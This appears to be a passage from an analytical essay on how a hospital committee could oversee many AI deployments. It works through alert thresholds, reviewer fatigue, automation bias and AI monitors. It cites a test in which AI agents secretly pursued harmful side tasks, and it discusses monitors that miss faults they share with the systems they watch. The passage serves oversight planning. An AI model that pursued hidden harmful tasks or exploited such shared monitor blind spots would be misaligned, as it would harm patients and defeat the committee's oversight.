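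Suppose each stalled car takes an agent ten minutes. Waymo's 70 agents could deal with 100 stalled cars in 20 minutes if they did nothing else. If a faulty update stopped all 3,000 cars, the last passenger would wait about seven hours. A fault in a base model shared by many hospital deployments could cause a similar surge.

### A thousand alerts a week

If a hospital's software monitors 100 deployments, each deployment produces ten alerts a week, and staff spend six minutes on each alert, handling them all takes 100 hours a week. The imaginary committee has about 65 hours a week for all its work.

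The committee could raise the threshold, so that the software sends an alert only when it rates an output as more suspicious. For example, suppose the 100 deployments produce 40,000 letters and messages a week, and 100 of these contain a serious fault. The software gives each one a suspicion score. The scores of harmless outputs follow a bell curve, and those of faulty outputs follow the same curve shifted up by 2.5 standard deviations. This would be a good monitor, which scores a faulty output above a harmless one 96% of the time. Moving the threshold would have these effects:

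| Alerts per week | Staff hours per week | Faults flagged | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 500 | 50 | 58 | 42 |
| 250 | 25 | 47 | 53 |
| 100 | 10 | 33 | 67 |

Cutting the work from 100 hours to 50 means missing another 12 serious faults a week. The members should make that choice themselves rather than accept a vendor's default setting, which may reflect how many alerts customers will tolerate. They could also set a lower threshold for high-risk deployments.

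A low threshold is useful only if staff have time to review the alerts it produces. With 50 hours for 1,000 alerts, they would have three minutes for each. If they recognised only half of the real faults at that speed, they would find 35. With the higher threshold and six minutes per alert, they could find 58.

Dashboards won't show the faults that the software misses. At 1,000 alerts a week, 30 faults are among the 39,000 outputs that nobody reads, and a random check of 100 of those outputs would have about a 7% chance of including a fault. Planting known faults would test the software faster.

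### How people's reviews get worse

In the example, 93% of the 1,000 alerts are false alarms, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start dismissing alerts by habit. This problem is older than today's AI. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, which would strengthen the habit.

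Reviewers can also trust a system too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A hospital therefore can't assume that an AI tool's output is safe because a senior doctor has approved it.

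Some recent evidence suggests that people lose skills when AI does part of their work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so the drop may have had another cause. But if the effect is real, an oversight body that relies on monitoring software for several years may find it harder to review a deployment without it.

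Reducing reviewers' workload too far can make them less attentive. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time, but add that people with too little to do can also get bored and lose track of what is happening. A reviewer who gets two alerts a day could miss one for that reason.

### AI systems as monitors

A second AI model could read the alerts, or all 40,000 outputs, without getting tired or bored. Kutasov, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested such monitors in *SHADE-Arena*, where AI agents had an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one. The best monitor rated a harmful run as more suspicious than a harmless one about 87% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but a hospital would still need to test its monitor on its own deployments.

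A monitor that works in one place can fail in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money. The company tried again with better models and oversight tools, plus a second AI agent acting as chief executive, and got much better results in its own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Models have advanced a lot since that 2025 trial, but a monitor tested on radiology reports still needs a new test before it is used on patients' messages.

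Monitors can also share the weaknesses of the systems they watch. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the study adjusted for those models' capability.

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the faults in a test that the staff designed. Suppose also that in real use, 40 of every 100 faults come from a weakness the monitor shares with the system it checks, and it catches none of those. If it still catches 80% of the other 60, it catches 48% of all faults in real use.

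Shared weaknesses matter most for faults that recur. If a monitor has a one-in-three chance of flagging each bad letter, and its misses are unrelated, it has about an 87% chance of flagging at least one of five. But a monitor that can't recognise the fault will miss it however often it recurs. Using a different base model for the monitor should help somewhat, though models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

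The monitor is itself a deployment, so the committee has to review it too. Using one monitor for all 100 deployments saves work, but a fault in it could hide faults in any of them.

### When does monitoring raise the span?

In the earlier estimate, the committee could cover 51 deployments on four base models, with each deployment needing 30 hours of routine review and 20 hours of incident work. If a monitor halved the routine review to 15 hours, the committee could cover 73 deployments, assuming nobody had to read the monitor's alerts.

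But ten alerts a week at six minutes each take 52 hours a year per deployment, which would cut the span to 29 deployments. With one alert a week, the span would be 63. The monitor stops saving time at about three alerts a week, not counting the hours the committee spends testing it.

With the thresholds in the table, one alert per deployment a week means that the software flags only a third of the faulty outputs. The committee can properly supervise 63 deployments only if the monitor finds the faults that reviewers used to find in the 15 hours they gave up. Otherwise, the committee covers more deployments but knows less about each one. To find out, staff could review a few randomly chosen deployments in the old way each year and check whether the monitor had already flagged the faults they find.

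A monitor that detects a fault within an hour won't help much if the committee meets every two weeks and nobody else is allowed to pause the tool.
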